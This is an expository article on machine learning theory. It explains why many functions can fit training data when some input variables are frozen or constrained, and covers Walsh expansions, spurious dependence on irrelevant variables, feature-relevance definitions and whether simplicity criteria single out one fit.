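# Non-uniqueness of interpolators under partial constraints: irrelevant variables and the choice of the simplest fit

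## Data that fix a function on only part of its inputs

Supervised learning fits a function to examples, each of which pairs an input (a list of values for some variables) with an output. A training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match those in the examples, so that the model can be used on other inputs. Usually many functions match the same examples, and they can give very different outputs elsewhere. If the examples are a random sample of the inputs that people care about, more examples will narrow the choice of function. But if the examples leave out a whole part of the input space, for instance because one variable never changes or two variables always move together, more examples from the same source won't fill the gap.

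Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give what must be close to the smallest case. The function to learn is the constant 1. Inputs have several variables, x₁, x₂ and so on, and x₁ equals 1 in every training example. The constant function 1 fits these data. The function x₁ fits them too, since it equals 1 whenever x₁ does. And so does every mixture

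a + (1 − a)x₁

for any real number a, because putting x₁ = 1 gives a + 1 − a = 1. The mixtures part company as soon as x₁ moves. At x₁ = −1 the mixture equals 2a − 1, which can be any number at all. An ordinary test set from the same source is no help, because x₁ = 1 throughout it and every mixture scores perfectly. Nor is the choice idle: the models that Pushkin and colleagues trained on this case ended up at noticeably different values of a, depending on a detail of their design.

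### Seen and unseen inputs

The *target* is the true function that labels the data, and it is defined on every possible input. The *seen region* is the set of inputs that training covers, and the *unseen region* is the rest. An *interpolator*, or *fit*, is any function that agrees with the target throughout the seen region; it can take any values in the unseen region. A variable is *constrained* if its values, alone or together with those of other variables, do not range freely in the seen region. A constrained variable that takes only one value there is *frozen*. In the smallest case, x₁ is frozen at 1, the seen region is every input with x₁ = 1, and all the mixtures are interpolators.

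Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave the set-up its present form in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They study the extreme case, in which training covers every input in the seen region and none outside it, the model fits all of them perfectly, and the score is the average loss over inputs drawn uniformly from the unseen region. In learning theory, a model's errors come from three sources: a model too limited to express the target, too few examples, and a training algorithm that settles on a bad solution. They chose this case because an expressive model with complete coverage of the seen region removes the first two, leaving only the question of which interpolator the algorithm reaches. Abbe and colleagues see no general reason why it should be the target.

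An input can be unseen because the sample happened to miss it or because a constraint excluded it. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues used inputs of 40 variables, each +1 or −1, with the majority vote of three of them as the target. They excluded every input on which two particular voters were both −1, which left roughly 825 billion permitted inputs, and sampled 32,768 of these. Most of the inputs missing from the training set were harmless omissions, because the target depends only on the three voters, and each of their six permitted patterns appeared in the sample more than five thousand times on average. Drawing more examples would have reduced the number of permitted inputs left unseen, but it would never have produced the excluded pair of votes.

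The distinction depends on the target having few relevant variables, as Abbe and colleagues note. If a function could depend arbitrarily on all 40 variables, every input would be its own pattern, and the data would not determine the function's value on any input missing from the sample, whether or not the source could produce it.

Structural gaps are common when inputs combine discrete parts. Pushkin and colleagues describe "holes" in the sampled domain, and their standard example is length. However densely someone samples arithmetic problems, the training set has a longest one, and all longer problems are unseen.

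### The Walsh expansion

Two formulas can look unrelated and still agree on every seen input, as 1 and x₁ do. To compare fits it helps to write every function in one standard way. For variables that take only the values +1 and −1 such a way exists, and it is the *Walsh expansion* (many authors call it the Fourier or Fourier–Walsh expansion): a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. The majority vote of three voters is the usual illustration. With +1 for yes and −1 for no,

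Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If the votes are 1, 1 and −1, the three single terms add up to ½. The product of the three votes is −1, so subtracting half of it brings the total to 1, the correct result.

O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, builds the expansion one input at a time. For each possible input there is a polynomial that equals 1 on that input and 0 on all the others. With two variables, the polynomial for the input (−1, −1) is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4. Multiplying each polynomial by the function's value on its input and adding the results gives a polynomial that equals the function on every input. Because each variable is always +1 or −1, any squared variable can be replaced by 1, so the expansion is a sum of products in which no variable occurs twice.

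The expansion is also unique. With n variables there are 2ⁿ inputs, so a function is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and the functions form a space of 2ⁿ dimensions. There are also 2ⁿ products of distinct variables, counting the empty product, 1. O'Donnell's construction shows that every function is a weighted sum of these products. Since the number of products equals the dimension of the space, they are linearly independent, and each function has only one set of weights.

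The coefficient of a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output times that product. In the majority function, the output matches the first voter's vote, x₁, on six of the eight inputs and differs on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. The average squared difference between two functions over all inputs equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients.

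The *degree* of a function is the number of variables in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient, so majority has degree 3. Recent theoretical work on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, uses the same definition, as in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026). When variables can take more than two values, squares and higher powers no longer reduce, so the degree counts repeated factors, and x₁²x₂ has degree 3.

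### The family of fits

Take any target f and any fit g. On the seen region they agree, so their difference g − f is zero there. Conversely, add to f any function that is zero on the seen region, and the sum is again a fit. The whole family is therefore

target + (any function that vanishes on the seen region).

The second term depends only on which inputs are missing, not on the target, so even very different targets have the same ambiguity if their data are missing the same inputs.

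If x₁ is frozen at 1 throughout training, then 1 − x₁ is zero on the seen region, and so is its product with any function. Every fit has the form f + (1 − x₁)h, where h is an arbitrary function of the variables. When the target is 1, setting h to the constant −(1 − a) gives the mixtures of 1 and x₁. Because h need not be constant, a fit can also depend on variables that were never frozen. For example, h = x₂ gives 1 + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 1 on all the training data but becomes 1 + 2x₂ when x₁ = −1.

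A missing pair works in the same way with a different factor. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then always 1, so (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0 on the seen region. Multiplied out, this becomes a rule for rewriting:

x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Wherever the product x₁x₂ occurs in a formula, the right-hand side can take its place without any change on the training data. Applied to the last term of the majority function, the rule turns x₁x₂x₃ into x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃, and majority becomes

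½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

This polynomial has degree 2, where majority has degree 3, and it matches majority on all six permitted voting patterns but not on the two missing ones. When voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it equals 1 although the majority is against. When all three vote no, it equals −3, which is not a possible verdict. It is off by 2 in both cases, so the squared error is 4 on two of the eight inputs and averages 1 over all eight. The coefficients give the same average, since four of them differ from majority's by ½ each, and four times ¼ is 1.

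Pushkin and colleagues apply the same constraint to ordinary multiplication. The target is x₁ · x₂ for whole numbers, and the training data contain only problems in which at least one factor is 1. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 answers every training problem correctly, but it gives 6 instead of 12 for 3 · 4.

Some constraints are much harder to notice. Abbe and colleagues used one in which the product of three variables is always 1, that is, x₀x₁x₂ = 1. None of the three is frozen. Take any two of them, and all four combinations of values occur in training, equally often. Someone who tabulated the variables singly and in pairs would find nothing missing, yet half of the input space is. Multiplying the constraint by one variable at a time gives the rules x₀x₁ = x₂, x₁x₂ = x₀ and x₂x₀ = x₁. Their target was

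x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀,

and on the seen region it coincides with x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁, which contains no products at all. On the unseen region x₀x₁x₂ is −1, every one of the rules changes sign, and the two functions are exact opposites on every input. At (1, 1, −1), for instance, the target is 0.75 and the alternative −0.75.

The table lists these constraints and the tied pair, in which two variables always have the same value. The last column gives the number of unseen inputs when there are three variables.

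| Constraint in training | What vanishes on the seen region | Rule for rewriting | Unseen inputs, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable frozen at 1 | 1 − x₁ | x₁ = 1 | 4 |
| Tied pair | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ = x₂ | 4 |
| Missing pair (−1, −1) | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2 |
| Tied triple | 1 − x₀x₁x₂ | x₀x₁ = x₂, and likewise for the other pairs | 4 |

That last column is also the size of the family. A function of n binary variables has 2ⁿ coefficients, and each seen input imposes one linear equation on them, independent of the others. The number of coefficients left free is 2ⁿ minus the number of seen inputs, which is the number of unseen ones. Put more simply, a fit may take any value it likes on each unseen input, and nothing else about it is open. For majority with the missing pair there are two unseen inputs, and every fit has the form

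Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(c + d·x₃)

for two free numbers c and d. The fit of degree 2 above is the one with c = 0 and d = ½. If outputs may only be +1 or −1, the family shrinks to four functions, two choices for each unseen input.

The dimension grows quickly with the number of variables. Abbe and colleagues ran their main experiments with 15 variables. With that many, one missing pair leaves 8,192 unseen inputs, so the family has 8,192 dimensions, and one frozen variable leaves 16,384. When the variables range over the real numbers, the unseen region usually contains infinitely many inputs, which makes the dimension infinite.

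The *vanishing ideal* of a set of points is the collection of all polynomials that are zero on that set. It is called an ideal because the sum of two such polynomials is also zero on the set, as is the product of one of them with any polynomial. This second property lets a short list of generators represent the whole ideal, which is why the single factor 1 − x₁ was enough above. For binary variables, the ideal always contains x₁² − 1, x₂² − 1 and so on, which let us replace each square with 1. The other generators depend on the constraint. If it involves only a few variables, these generators need only those variables, however many others the input has.

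Finding generators for an unfamiliar constraint is routine. For a single point, the ideal has one generator per variable, the variable minus its value at that point. For several points, the ideal is the intersection of the ideals of the individual points, and standard algorithms compute its generators. Abbe and colleagues do this for the two points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and recover x₁ − x₂, the generator for the tied pair. For binary inputs, the only generator needed besides the polynomials xᵢ² − 1 is the function that equals 1 on the unseen region and 0 on the seen region. This function is (1 − x₁)/2 for the frozen variable and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4 for the missing pair.

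Two functions belong to the same class if their difference lies in the vanishing ideal. Perfect training data determine only the class, so choosing one function from it requires another criterion, such as the degree profile, which compares how much weight two functions carry at each degree.

### One function, many parameter settings

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches over parameter settings rather than over functions directly. "There are many solutions" can therefore mean that many settings give the same function or that different functions fit the data, and only the second is a problem.

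In the smallest case, the model b + w·x₁ has zero training error whenever b + w = 1. These settings form a line, and each point on it defines a different function. For example, b = 1 and w = 0 gives the constant 1, while b = 0 and w = 1 gives x₁. If the model is instead b + u·v·x₁, with w replaced by a product of two parameters, some different settings define the same function. With b fixed, u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ give the same output on every input, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds. Neural networks have a lot of this second kind of redundancy. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes.

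*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) distinguishes two sets of parameter settings. The *interpolating parameter set* contains every setting with zero training error. The *teacher-equivalent set* lies inside it and contains the settings that reproduce the target (the "teacher") on the entire input space. In large networks, the teacher-equivalent set can have very high dimension, so the existence of many zero-error settings is poor evidence that the data leave the function undetermined. The model b + w·x₁ has only two parameters, yet the data leave its function undetermined if x₁ has the same value in every training example.

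### What restores uniqueness

More data can determine the function, provided they come from the unseen region. How much each new example narrows the choice depends on which functions are allowed. If every function is allowed, an example fixes the value only at its own input. If the majority data also include the single case in which voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the numbers c and d above must satisfy c + d = 0. One free number remains, so the value on the last unseen input is still completely open. With 15 variables, all 8,192 missing inputs would be needed to leave only one function.

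The alternative to adding examples is to allow fewer functions. Abbe and colleagues mention that majority has a symmetry in which flipping every vote flips the result. Suppose a model can express only functions with this property. The unseen input (−1, −1, 1) is the negation of (1, 1, −1), which has output 1 in the training data, so the model must output −1. In the same way, the output at (1, 1, 1) determines the output at (−1, −1, −1), and both missing values are correct. The restriction also rules out the degree-2 fit, because its terms x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ do not change sign when all the votes do.

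Limiting the degree can also leave only one function that fits the data. Abbe and colleagues consider a seen region that consists of all inputs with at most r entries equal to −1, and they prove that exactly one function of degree at most r fits any given target there. Among any r + 1 variables, at least one equals 1, so the product of the corresponding factors (xᵢ − 1) is zero. Expanding it lets us write the product of those r + 1 variables in terms of products of fewer variables, and repeating this step removes every term above degree r. A fit therefore exists for every target. There are as many products of at most r variables as there are inputs in the seen region, since both correspond to the ways of choosing up to r positions out of n. The fit therefore has as many unknown coefficients as equations, and because a solution exists for every possible list of outputs, each solution is unique.

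The smallest interesting instance has three variables and r = 1. The seen region is (1, 1, 1) and the three inputs with a single −1. If the target is the product x₁x₂x₃, the only fit of degree 1 is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which is wrong on every unseen input. At (−1, −1, 1) it equals −3 where the target is 1, and at (−1, −1, −1) it equals −5 where the target is −1. The fit cannot equal the target because the functions of degree 1 do not include x₁x₂x₃. When a restricted class leaves only one fit, that fit is the target only if the class contains the target, as the symmetric class contained majority.

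A theorem in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives conditions under which restricting the function class selects the correct function. The problem has finite size n, one input is held out of training, and the class depends on a number of iterations k. The structure of the class leaves only two functions that could fit the training data, the target and one rival. The target belongs to the class if k is at least n − 1 and has no common factor with n. The rival is excluded if k has a common factor with n − 1. When all these conditions hold, the target is the only function in the class with zero training loss, so any function in the class that fits the training data is also correct on the held-out input. For n = 4, three iterations meet the conditions. The theorem does not cover five iterations, because 5 and 3 have no common factor, so increasing k can remove the guarantee.

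### Interpolators chosen at random

Practitioners rarely have a symmetry or a divisibility condition to rely on, and yet large networks with far more parameters than examples often do well on new data. One explanation looks to the training algorithm: gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to lower the error, may lead towards good interpolators and away from bad ones. Yoshida and colleagues look to the model instead. Suppose someone picks a setting at random from the whole interpolating parameter set, with no help from any algorithm. They prove that, above a certain number of training samples, the chosen function has a generalization error of exactly zero with probability 1. The number of samples that suffices is

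(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the teacher-equivalent set) + 1.

Each training sample imposes an equation on the parameters. Teacher-equivalent settings satisfy every such equation. Other settings may fit the samples so far, but with probability one, each new sample lowers the dimension of the set of these wrong settings by at least one. After enough samples, this set has a lower dimension than the set of teacher-equivalent settings. An interpolator picked at random will then almost surely be teacher-equivalent, just as a random point on a sheet of paper will almost surely miss a given line. The guarantee covers almost all interpolators, but a particular wrong one may remain.

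Redundant parameters raise the threshold only slightly, because they add to both dimensions at once. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers, the threshold is at most the number of parameters in the target network plus one, whatever the size of the trained network. A target network with 10 inputs, three hidden units and one output has 37 parameters, so 38 samples suffice. For fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, the threshold grows slowly with the width of the trained network. With a target network of the same shape and a trained network with 100 hidden units, the paper's formula gives 135 samples, while the trained network has 1,201 parameters.

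Yoshida and colleagues checked the bound on linear networks of two, four and six layers. Gradient descent might favour some interpolators over others, so they used a guess-and-check search instead, and collected 1,000 networks with a training loss below 0.01 for each sample size. Beyond the threshold, test losses were low for all three depths but not zero, as expected for networks that only nearly interpolate the data. They found the same pattern with LeNet, a small image classifier, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. This result is less direct because the threshold rests on an estimated dimension and the main run used the optimizer Adam instead of guess-and-check, although a search without gradients gave largely similar results.

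The theorem requires that the outputs contain no noise, that some setting of the model reproduce the target exactly, and that both model and target be analytic functions, meaning that near every point a convergent power series describes them. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) establishes a weaker kind of regularity by confirming a conjecture of Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney that the error of a uniformly random interpolator concentrates around a typical value, which need not be zero.

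For their theorem, Yoshida and colleagues measure generalization error on the same distribution that supplies the training samples, and they require this distribution to have a density on the input space. A teacher-equivalent setting then matches the target at every point in that space, not merely on average, but the theorem does not cover inputs outside it. Binary inputs fail the density requirement because they are isolated points. A frozen variable also fails it if the input space is supposed to include the variable's other values, since the training data then lie on a slice of zero volume. One can apply the theorem to the slice alone, but "equivalent to the target" then means equivalent on the slice.

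In the smallest case, the target is 1, x₁ is frozen at 1, and x₂ varies over an interval. The model b + w·x₁ + v·x₂ has three parameters. On the slice, it equals the target when b + w = 1 and v = 0, and these settings form a one-dimensional set. The threshold is therefore 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 samples. With three samples, almost every interpolator has v = 0 and so matches the target at every value of x₂ on the slice, including those not sampled. At x₁ = −1, however, the same interpolators give 1 − 2w, and more samples from the slice would put no further condition on w.

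## What it means to depend on a variable the target ignores

A function *depends* on a variable if, for some input, changing that variable and nothing else changes the output. Majority depends on voter 1, since voter 1 decides the result whenever the other two disagree. For variables that take the values +1 and −1, the Walsh expansion lists the dependences. Collect the terms that contain x₁ and take x₁ out as a factor:

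f = g + x₁h,

where neither g nor h contains x₁. Flipping x₁ changes the output by 2h, up to sign. If all the coefficients in h are zero, the flip never has an effect. If any of them is not zero, h differs from zero on at least one input, because the zero function has only one expansion, and on that input the flip does have an effect. A function therefore depends on exactly the variables that occur in its expansion.

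A variable is *ignored* if the target does not depend on it anywhere in the full input space. A learned model has a *spurious dependence* if its output changes with an ignored variable on at least one possible input, seen or unseen.

### Dependence inside the seen region

*Multiple-Valued Index Generation Functions* (Sasao, 2013) applies the same test to the seen inputs alone, for logic circuits. Circuit designers often specify a function on some inputs and leave the rest open. Such a function depends on a variable if two specified inputs differ only in that variable and have different outputs. The variable is then called *essential*, and every formula for the function must contain it. If a variable is not essential, at least one formula omits it, though others may include it.

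Every seen input has x₁ = 1. No two of them differ in x₁, so x₁ cannot be essential on the seen region, and no test there can distinguish the constant function 1 from the function x₁.

In the tied triple x₀x₁x₂ = 1, flipping any one variable breaks the constraint, so none of the three is essential. But the product x₀x₁ equals −1 on half of the seen inputs, so a formula can leave out any one of the variables but not all three. Sasao's opening example has six inputs of five binary variables, each with a different output. No two of the inputs differ in only one place, so again no variable is essential. Telling six outputs apart still takes at least three variables. The sets {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₂, x₄} are both sufficient.

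Two training inputs that differ only in one variable but have different target values are enough to prove that the target depends on that variable. But if even one possible input is missing from the data, the data cannot prove that the target ignores a variable. A fit can have any value at an unseen input, including one that differs from its value at the neighbouring input where only that variable is flipped, so some fit depends on the variable. This is true even of variables that varied freely in training and had no effect. For example, if x₁ is frozen at 1 in training, the fit 1 + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 on all the training data, but it depends on x₂ when x₁ is 0.

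### Keeping, dropping and swapping

A learner can keep a variable that the target ignores. If the target is x₂ and x₁ is frozen at 1, the fit x₁x₂ matches the target but also depends on x₁. Trained models sometimes keep a frozen variable in part, as Pushkin and colleagues found for the constant target. Small samples can have a similar effect without any structural gap. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, ran C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, on a problem with three relevant and three irrelevant variables. Five of the tree's 15 decision points tested irrelevant variables, and the error rate was 24.3%. It fell to 11.1% when the input included only the relevant variables.

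A learner can also drop a variable that the target uses. If the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ is fixed at 1 during training, the function x₂ fits the data but is wrong on every input with x₁ = −1. This reverses the earlier example, in which x₂ was the target and x₁x₂ was the fit. The two targets produce identical training data, so no rule that uses only the data can return the right function in both cases.

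With the tied triple, a learner can ignore the variables that the target uses and depend on one that the target ignores. Suppose the target is x₀x₁ and the learned function is x₂. The two agree throughout the seen region, where x₀x₁x₂ = 1. In the unseen region x₀x₁ = −x₂, so every output of the learned function is wrong there. The learned function has degree 1 and uses one variable, while the target has degree 2 and uses two. By either measure the simplest fit is the spurious one, so a learner that prefers simple functions would learn x₂ instead of the target.

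A fit can also depend on the right variables and still be wrong. Abbe and colleagues built a target from three products of the tied variables. The target and the degree-1 fit both depend on all three variables, but they have opposite signs everywhere in the unseen region. The fit has no spurious dependence, so checking which variables it uses would not reveal the error.

### Strong and weak relevance

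Machine learning researchers ran into these problems in the 1990s, when they tried to remove useless variables before training. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, compared four definitions of a relevant variable on one small example. In the notation used here, the example has five variables, with x₄ = −x₂ and x₅ = −x₃ on every input, which leaves eight inputs, all equally likely. The target is x₁x₂, which equals −x₁x₄ on these inputs.

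| A variable is relevant if | Relevant variables in the example |
|---|---|
| every formula for the labels contains it | x₁ |
| knowing it alone changes the probability of some label | none |
| knowing it changes the probability of some combination of the label and the other variables | all five |
| knowing it changes the probability of some label when all the other variables are known | x₁ |

None of these answers is satisfactory, because a predictor needs x₁ and either x₂ or x₄, but does not need x₃ or x₅. John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A variable is *strongly relevant* if it passes the last test in the table. It is *weakly relevant* if it fails that test but changes the probability of a label given some subset of the other variables. In the example, x₁ is strongly relevant, x₂ and x₄ are weakly relevant, and x₃ and x₅ are irrelevant.

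If the labels contain no noise, a variable is strongly relevant exactly when it is essential in Sasao's sense, because both definitions require two inputs that can occur, differ only in that variable and have different labels. Kohavi and John restate the idea in terms of the best possible classifier, one that knows the full distribution of inputs and labels. A variable is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier less accurate.

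Both degrees of relevance are relative to the distribution of the inputs, so if that distribution has a gap, they can be right about the data but may be wrong about the target. In the swap example, with target x₀x₁ and the tied triple, all three variables are weakly relevant because x₂ determines the label by itself, x₀ and x₁ determine it together, and any one of the three is redundant given the other two. The classification therefore doesn't separate the variables that the target uses from the one it ignores. A frozen variable is irrelevant whatever the target is, so if x₁ is frozen, it counts as irrelevant even when the target is x₁x₂.

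### The fewest variables

*Learning with Many Irrelevant Features* (Almuallim and Dietterich, 1991) proposed choosing among redundant variables by preferring the smallest set that determines the labels. Its algorithm, FOCUS, searches through all subsets of the variables to find that set. On the constant target with x₁ frozen, the smallest set is empty, which is correct. On the swap, it contains only x₂.

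John and colleagues illustrate the danger with medical records that include each patient's social security number. Suppose the other entries also determine the diagnosis, but only when several are combined. The social security number identifies the patient, so it alone determines every diagnosis in the records, and FOCUS selects only that variable. A model trained on it will be nearly useless for new patients. Writing the number as a string of binary digits doesn't help if determining the diagnosis requires more of the other variables than the string has digits.

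The smallest set of variables that determines the output need not be unique either. *Information-Theoretical Mining of Determining Sets for Partially Defined Functions*, by Simovici, Pletea and Vetro, gives a table with four variables and nine distinct inputs. In it, x₁ and x₃ determine the output, and so do x₁ and x₄, but no other pair or single variable does. For a new input with x₁ = x₃ = x₄ = 0, the table implies an output of 1 if we use x₁ and x₃, and 2 if we use x₁ and x₄.

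Simovici and colleagues prove that adding inputs to such a table can only remove sets of variables from the list of those that determine the output. The size of the smallest set can therefore grow with more data but never shrink. Sasao generated random tables with 20 binary variables in which every input had its own output. With 63 inputs, about 8 variables were enough on average, and with 1,023 inputs it took about 16. The short tables needed fewer variables because they had fewer inputs to tell apart, not because of a simple rule behind the labels, which were random.

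### Which inputs count as possible

The definition of dependence requires specifying which inputs are possible. Suppose x₁ equals 1 in every training input and in every input the model will ever receive. Then no possible input has x₁ = −1, so x₁ and the constant 1 are the same function, and a model that uses x₁ in place of the constant 1 makes no mistake.

Using such a variable can even be necessary. Kohavi and John describe a classifier that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with zero. It has no adjustable threshold, but the weight on a variable that always equals 1 can act as one. That variable is irrelevant under every definition above, yet removing it would severely limit the classifier. Kohavi and John consider such cases rare and still recommend removing irrelevant variables in general.

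It is often less clear whether a variable could change. Pendulum experiments in one laboratory all take place under the same gravity, so a formula that computes the period from the length alone can fit their results perfectly. Whether it is a mistake to leave out gravity depends on whether anyone intends to use the formula where gravity is different, such as on the Moon.

Some constraints come from how people encode data. John and colleagues mention the usual encoding of a four-valued attribute such as colour, which gives each colour its own variable, equal to 1 for that colour and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of the four variables is 1, so changing only one of them always produces an impossible input. Under the definition of dependence, no function therefore depends on any of them, even if the label is the colour itself. It makes sense to treat the four as one variable with four values and to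 change the colour as a whole.

Another difficulty arises when people know the target only through the data. In circuit design, there may be no target beyond the data. Simovici and colleagues note that an input can be unspecified because the designer has no interest in its output. Every fit is then equally correct, and one with fewer variables saves wiring and power. A fit's dependence on a variable can't be spurious in this case, because there is no true function to compare it with.

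A diagnosis is different, because a physician could examine a patient unlike any in the records and there would be a right answer, even though the records do not contain it. People are confident that the diagnosis does not depend on the social security number because they know something about illness. The records alone would not justify that confidence. If no one can label new inputs, only background knowledge of this kind can support the claim that a dependence is spurious.

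### Measuring dependence

A trained model accepts any input, including those its training data left out, so its dependence on a variable is measurable even when the target's is not. One method is to compute the model's expansion coefficients over the full space. Abbe and colleagues did this during training, averaging over all 32,768 combinations of values of their 15 binary variables. With many more variables, a random sample from the full space gives an estimate.

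The average must run over the full space to recover the coefficients. For the mixture a + (1 − a)x₁, the average output over both values of x₁ is a, and the average of the output times x₁ is 1 − a. Over the seen region alone, both averages equal 1, whatever a is.

The coefficients also give each variable an *influence*, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that contain it. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio et al., 2022) uses influence to predict errors on unseen inputs. In the notation f = g + x₁h, the influence of x₁ is the average of h² over all inputs. If the function's outputs are always +1 or −1, a variable's influence is also the probability that flipping it on a random input changes the output. In majority, x₁ occurs in two terms with coefficients ½ and −½, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and voter 1 does decide the result in half of all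 cases.

A variable's influence is zero only if the function doesn't depend on it, but it can be tiny even when the function does. For example, a function of 15 variables might equal −1 on one input and 1 on all the others. Flipping a given variable changes the output on just two of the 32,768 inputs, so each variable has an influence of 1/16,384. A random sample could easily miss a dependence like this.

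The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a variable is to change that variable in an input and compare the model's outputs. For a frozen variable, this means setting it to a value it never had in training. But changing one variable at a time from training inputs can miss a dependence. In the fit 1 + x₂ − x₁x₂, flipping x₂ has no effect when x₁ = 1, so the dependence on x₂ appears only if x₁ changes too.

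None of these methods can show on its own that a dependence is spurious, because that also requires knowing how the target behaves when the variable changes.

### The cost of dropping a frozen variable

When the target is known, the error that follows from dropping a frozen variable is easy to calculate. Let the target be linear, with constant term c₀ and a coefficient cᵢ for each variable xᵢ, and let xₖ be frozen at 1. During training the term cₖxₖ is just the constant cₖ. A linear model that drops xₖ adds this amount to its own constant term, which becomes c₀ + cₖ, and learns the other coefficients correctly. The target minus the learned function is then

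cₖxₖ − cₖ = cₖ(xₖ − 1).

The target minus the model is zero at xₖ = 1 and −2cₖ at xₖ = −1, so the squared error is 4cₖ² on every unseen input. For the target 2 + 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ frozen at 1 in training, the model learns 5 + x₂. At x₁ = −1 the target is −1 + x₂, so the model is too high by 6 and the squared error is 36, which equals 4 · 3².

Abbe and colleagues obtain the same result, up to a small remainder, for the linear networks they analyse. They point out that the factor 4 depends on convention. Averaging over the whole input space halves the error, because the seen half contributes nothing. Many researchers also define the loss as half the squared error, which halves it again and leaves cₖ².

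The calculation also covers a model with weight w on the frozen variable xₖ. Its constant term is c₀ + cₖ − w, and its squared error in the unseen half is 4(cₖ − w)². If the target does not depend on xₖ, then cₖ = 0 and the error is 4w². If the target does depend on xₖ, the error is zero only when w = cₖ, but the data do not constrain w.

For targets with products, the influence of xₖ replaces cₖ². If the target is g + xₖh, dropping xₖ gives g + h. The target minus this fit is h(xₖ − 1), so the average squared error in the unseen half is four times the influence of xₖ.

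In a 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues work through a function in which x₁ acts as a pointer: the output is x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. Suppose x₂ is frozen at 1 during training. A learner that drops x₂ computes x₃ where it should compute x₂x₃. The influence of x₂ is ½, because x₂ matters only when the pointer selects it, so the average squared error on the unseen half, where x₂ = −1, is 2. They compare this with the fit that has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which outputs 0 on every unseen input. Its squared error there is only 1, although it keeps x₂ even in terms where the target does not include it. For any target with outputs +1 and −1, dropping the frozen variable gives a lower error than outputting 0 only if the variable's influence is below ¼.

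### Scores computed from training data

Practitioners often rank variables by an importance score computed from the training data. If x₁ is always 1 in training, the targets x₂ and x₁x₂ produce the same data, so x₁ gets the same score for both, even though only x₁x₂ depends on x₁. No formula using only this data can score x₁ correctly for both targets.

With the tied triple, a score can favour the wrong variable. Relief, an algorithm that John and colleagues discuss, draws a training example and finds its nearest neighbours with the same label and with a different label. A variable loses a point if it differs between the example and the same-label neighbour, and gains a point if it differs between the example and the other neighbour. If the target is x₀x₁ and there are no variables outside the triple, only four inputs satisfy the constraint. For each of them, the same-label neighbour differs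 in x₀ and x₁, and the other neighbour differs in x₂ and in either x₀ or x₁. So x₂ gains 1 point per example, while x₀ and x₁ each lose half a point on average if Relief breaks ties at random. John and colleagues used a version of Relief in their experiments and discarded variables that scored below zero. Here that rule would discard both variables that the target uses and keep only x₂.

Another common score measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one variable's values are shuffled among the training examples. Shuffling a frozen variable changes nothing, since all its values are the same. Shuffling x₂ in the tied triple breaks the constraint in about half the examples, so it tests the model on unseen inputs, and a model that has learned x₂ will do badly. The training data fit both x₀x₁ and x₂, but accuracy is still measured against the old labels, which remain correct if the target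 is x₀x₁ but not if it is x₂.

Held-out data from the same source can help detect dependence on an irrelevant variable if that variable sometimes fails to match the label. John and colleagues built a data set in which one variable matched the label 75% of the time but played no part in the target. C4.5 put this variable at the root of its decision tree and had an error rate of 18.8%. The error fell to zero when they removed variables one at a time, judging each removal by cross-validation, which trains on part of the training set and tests on the rest. Cross-validation could detect the problem because the variable failed to match the label in a quarter of the cases. If a variable matches the label in every case, it also matches in the held-out cases, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

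## Simplicity criteria and whether they single out one fit

Every fit matches the training data equally well, so choosing among them requires some further ranking of functions. The usual proposal is to choose the simplest, which settles the choice only if a single fit is simplest. Several common measures of simplicity produce ties, some among infinitely many fits, and the measures that select a single fit often disagree about which one. The selected fit also may not be the target, and training may not find it.

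### Degree and the degree profile

A *minimum-degree fit* is any interpolator of the lowest possible degree. Pushkin and colleagues give an example with infinitely many. The target is x₂² + x₂ + 1, the variables are real numbers, and x₁ is frozen at 1. With two variables, all the functions

x₂² + x₂ + 1 + (x₁ − 1)(a + bx₁ + cx₂)

fit the data and have degree 2, whatever the numbers a, b and c. No polynomial of lower degree fits, because at x₁ = 1 it would have to equal a quadratic in x₂. The target is the member with a = b = c = 0, and it is the only one that ignores x₁. Setting c = 1 and the other two to zero gives x₂² + x₁x₂ + 1, which has the same degree but becomes x₂² − x₂ + 1 when x₁ = −1.

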